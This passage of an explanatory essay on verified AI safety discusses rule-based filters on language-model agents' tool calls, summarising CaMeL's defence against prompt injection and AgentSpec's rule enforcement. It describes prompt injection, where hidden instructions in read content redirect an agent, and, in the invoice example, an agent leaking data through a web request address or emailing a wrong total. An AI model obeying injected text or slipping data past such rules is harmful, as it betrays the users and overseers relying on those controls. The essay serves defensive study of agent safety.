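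The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one of several safety methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect early, partial successes such as verified sensors and remote off-switches. They disagree about how much further verification can go. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Developers cannot currently prove such bounds for broad harms in the real world, so the proposal would effectively ban the technology unless regulators accepted estimates.

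### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Narrow guarantees are most useful where the property is narrow, and language-model agents' actions have many such properties. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as one that sends an email to a given address. Ordinary software carries out each request, so it can check the request against a rule first.

This arrangement makes several of the five premises easier to satisfy. If every call goes through one program, a filter there covers all the agent's tools. The filter needs no neural network to interpret the symbols, because it reads the same address the mail server will use. An email can also wait while the filter checks it, and a rule about recipients needs no model of the wider world.

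*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The paper's system, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a program before it processes any untrusted data. It then tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

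Even when enforcement is reliable, rules can prevent only the dangers they cover. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write rules that specify when to check an action, what to check and how to respond. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by agents controlling simulated robots. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, 95.56% of the actions flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazardous actions. Current models would probably write better rules than o1, though someone would still have to judge whether the rules were complete.

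Suppose a company asks an agent to read an invoice and email the total to its accounting department. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file would block the task. Engineers could instead allow emails only to company addresses. The agent could still leak the invoice by requesting a web page whose address contains the invoice's text, so they would have to restrict web requests too. With both rules, the agent cannot use email or the web to send the invoice outside the company, but it can still email the accounting department the wrong total. To prevent that, the engineers would need a rule that specifies the right total for any invoice, including those with taxes or discounts they did not expect.
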